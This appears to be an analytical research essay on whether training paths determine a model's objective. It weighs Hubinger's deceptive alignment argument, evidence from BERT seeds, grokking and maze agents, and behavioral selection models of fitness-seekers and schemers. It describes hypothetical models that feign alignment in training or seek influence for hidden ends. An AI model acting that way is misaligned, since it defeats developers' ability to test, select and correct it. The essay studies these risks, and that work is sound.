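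Training several models and keeping the best requires a high spread, because there is nothing to choose between if all runs have the same objective. Hubinger describes the difficulty as how many bits "underwater" developers start. At 10 bits, about one run in 1,000 would be aligned, so selection might be enough, but at 10,000 bits it would be hopeless.

Even with a 10-bit disadvantage, a developer would need about 3,100 runs for a 95% chance that at least one was aligned, and would then have to find it. If a test passed every aligned model and wrongly passed 1% of the others, only about one in eleven of the models that passed would be aligned. Passing such a test provides less than 7 bits of evidence, which isn't enough to offset the 10-bit disadvantage.

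In Hubinger's scenario, tests on the training data provide no bits, because every candidate behaves the same on that data. He guesses that reading a model's written reasoning might provide about two bits. A poor test can also select models that scored well by luck, as it did with Jordan's image classifiers.

Trusting an unexamined run and choosing among runs are therefore incompatible for the same outcome. Screening several runs for their objectives makes sense only if the developer expects the objectives to vary, and in that case examining one run gives no reason to trust another. A developer could still reasonably expect two runs to be equally capable and screen them for differences in objective.

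### What the 2022 evidence measured

Hubinger said in the talk that the question was whether the path mattered for "functional behavior off training". A footnote explains that this means behaviour outside the training distribution, since all the models under discussion behave alike within it. Of the five pieces of evidence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, only the BERT experiment clearly measured such behaviour.

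"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" measured how much off-distribution behaviour varies with the seed. Its results are good evidence against expecting every run to generalize alike. Using them as evidence that the order of learning fixes a model's objective requires two more premises. The first is that the copies differed because they learned things in a different order, which McCoy and colleagues could not determine from the finished models. The second is that objectives vary in the way that shortcuts for judging sentences do.

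In Hubinger's reinforcement learning example, the outcome is performance on the training task. The deceptive alignment argument is about models that all do well in training, so it needs the premise that these models differ in what they have learned to pursue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 maze agents are more relevant, because many of them had learned the task and still made different choices in a new situation.

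In the selective reporting example, researchers train many times and publish the best run, which makes a statistically significant result much more likely. This example requires only that scores vary between runs. If a method makes no difference and each run has a 5% chance of looking significant, 20 runs give a 64% chance that at least one does. The networks might all be equally good and differ only in their luck on the test set. A conclusion about generalization requires assuming that the scores reflect real differences, and a conclusion about objectives requires assuming still more.

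Hubinger used grokking on an arithmetic task as evidence for low path dependence. The example shows low persistence, because an accuracy check halfway through training would have been misleading about the final result. If every run found the general rule, it would also show a low spread in answers to new sums. It does not show a low spread in mechanism, because networks that add correctly can use different frequencies.

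According to another footnote to the talk, grokking did not happen in this example without weight decay. Hubinger took this as a sign that weight decay biases training toward simple solutions, but allowed that without it there may be too little gradient to change anything. Under either explanation, the final network depended strongly on weight decay, so the same experiment supports low dependence on early training and high dependence on the training recipe. Later work found that whether a run groks can also depend on chance.

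Applying grokking to objectives assumes that something keeps pushing a model towards one particular objective after it already performs well. Weight decay apparently provides that push in arithmetic tasks, but according to Hubinger's step 5, almost nothing does for a deceptively aligned model. Someone who expects late convergence has to explain why training would favour the simpler objective when both objectives lead to the same answers.

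Mingard and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with random sampling comes closest to what the low path dependence argument needs. Random sampling has no training path, so if it finds each solution about as often as gradient descent does, one can predict the results of training without tracking that path.

The work supports a closed form for the bias of training. A match with that form does not show that all runs end alike, because the form can give two rules equal odds.

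The outcome also differed, because Mingard and colleagues identified a solution by the answers a network gives to test inputs, and two models with different objectives can give the same answers. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the match extends to unfamiliar inputs, to objectives, and to much larger networks. The match must also hold when developers change the order of the data or intervene partway through training, because results that agree under ordinary shuffling could still differ greatly after a deliberate change.

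Comments on the 2022 post added two more cases. As evidence against path dependence, one commenter cited the finding that language models of many sizes form induction heads, which help them continue repeated text, at about the same point in training. This shows little variation in when one mechanism forms, and the same commenter had found the timing very sensitive to how a model encodes the positions of words. Another commenter pointed to "ossification", in which earlier training leaves a network less able to learn from later data. Here the outcome that depends on earlier training is the loss.

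### How training selects motivations

More recent arguments describe particular paths in less detail. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from the idea that a pattern of computation gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. It identifies three kinds of motivation that gain as much influence as possible this way. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake. Schemers want influence as a means to something else. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that happen to produce the best-rewarded behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the same three kinds to extend worries about reward-seeking models to other fitness-seekers.

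All three kinds of motivation behave the same way in training, so something else must determine which one training produces. The 2025 post calls this the implicit prior, which includes simplicity, speed, counting and the influence of pretraining. The post mentions path-dependent arguments only in a single parenthesis, so in its basic form the model makes the same kind of claim as Hubinger's low path dependence case. It needs the probability of each motivation to depend on selection and the prior, and only slightly on the order in which motivations arise.

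Some of its details do depend on the path training takes. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without acquiring hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Pretraining therefore has a lasting effect on these models, as it does when a strategy starts at a frequency of zero. The post also suggests that a schemer that only needs to earn reward during training might become a reward-seeker as its unused tendencies fade. This is a claim of low persistence, and it contradicts step 5 of Hubinger's argument.

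The post then adds developers who test their models and change the training if they dislike the results. This selection by people needs tests that distinguish the motivations. One possible test is to honestly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if that leads the developers to train the tendency away, while a model that cares about its future influence should refuse.

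*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) concedes that the original left out many concrete paths by which motivations can arise, as well as reflection, which the follow-up says might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. The follow-up predicts that motivations will keep changing during deployment, particularly once models have better memory and can keep learning. In that case, even perfect persistence up to the end of training would not be enough for a developer to predict what a model will pursue a year later.

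The table gives each argument's pairing and the quantity it needs, with the most relevant evidence so far.

| Argument | Pairing | Quantity | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception follows if knowledge of training comes before good proxies | Order of learning and objective | Response, then persistence | No direct test. In image classifiers, Park and colleagues found that later training erased the effect of early training. |
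| Deceptive goals are simpler or more numerous | Order of learning and objective | Response close to zero, plus a bias towards deceptive goals | Mingard and colleagues support the first part for answers to test inputs. Nobody has measured the bias. |
| Training moves to the nearest goal that earns full reward (Carlsmith) | Goal at the time the model understands its situation, and final objective | Response, then persistence | No direct test |
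| A check halfway through training is reliable | Seed or new recipe, and objective or mechanism | Persistence | *PolyPythias* could not predict performance from partial runs. For objectives, there is one run of o3. |
| An early correction lasts | Intervention, and off-distribution behaviour or objective | Response in the intended direction | Mixed for behaviour, with support from *Alignment Pretraining*. Untested for objectives. |
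| One good run or laboratory vouches for another | Seed and settings, and objective | Low spread and low response | Holds for the accuracy of many image classifiers. Fails for BERT's behaviour on some unfamiliar sentences. |
| Developers can train several models and keep the best | Seed and objective | Spread, plus a test that detects it | Maze agents differ in what they pursue. Audits find some planted goals in language models. |
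| Selection and a prior determine motivations | Order of learning and objective | Response close to zero | No direct test. The 2026 follow-up concedes that the model omits concrete paths. |
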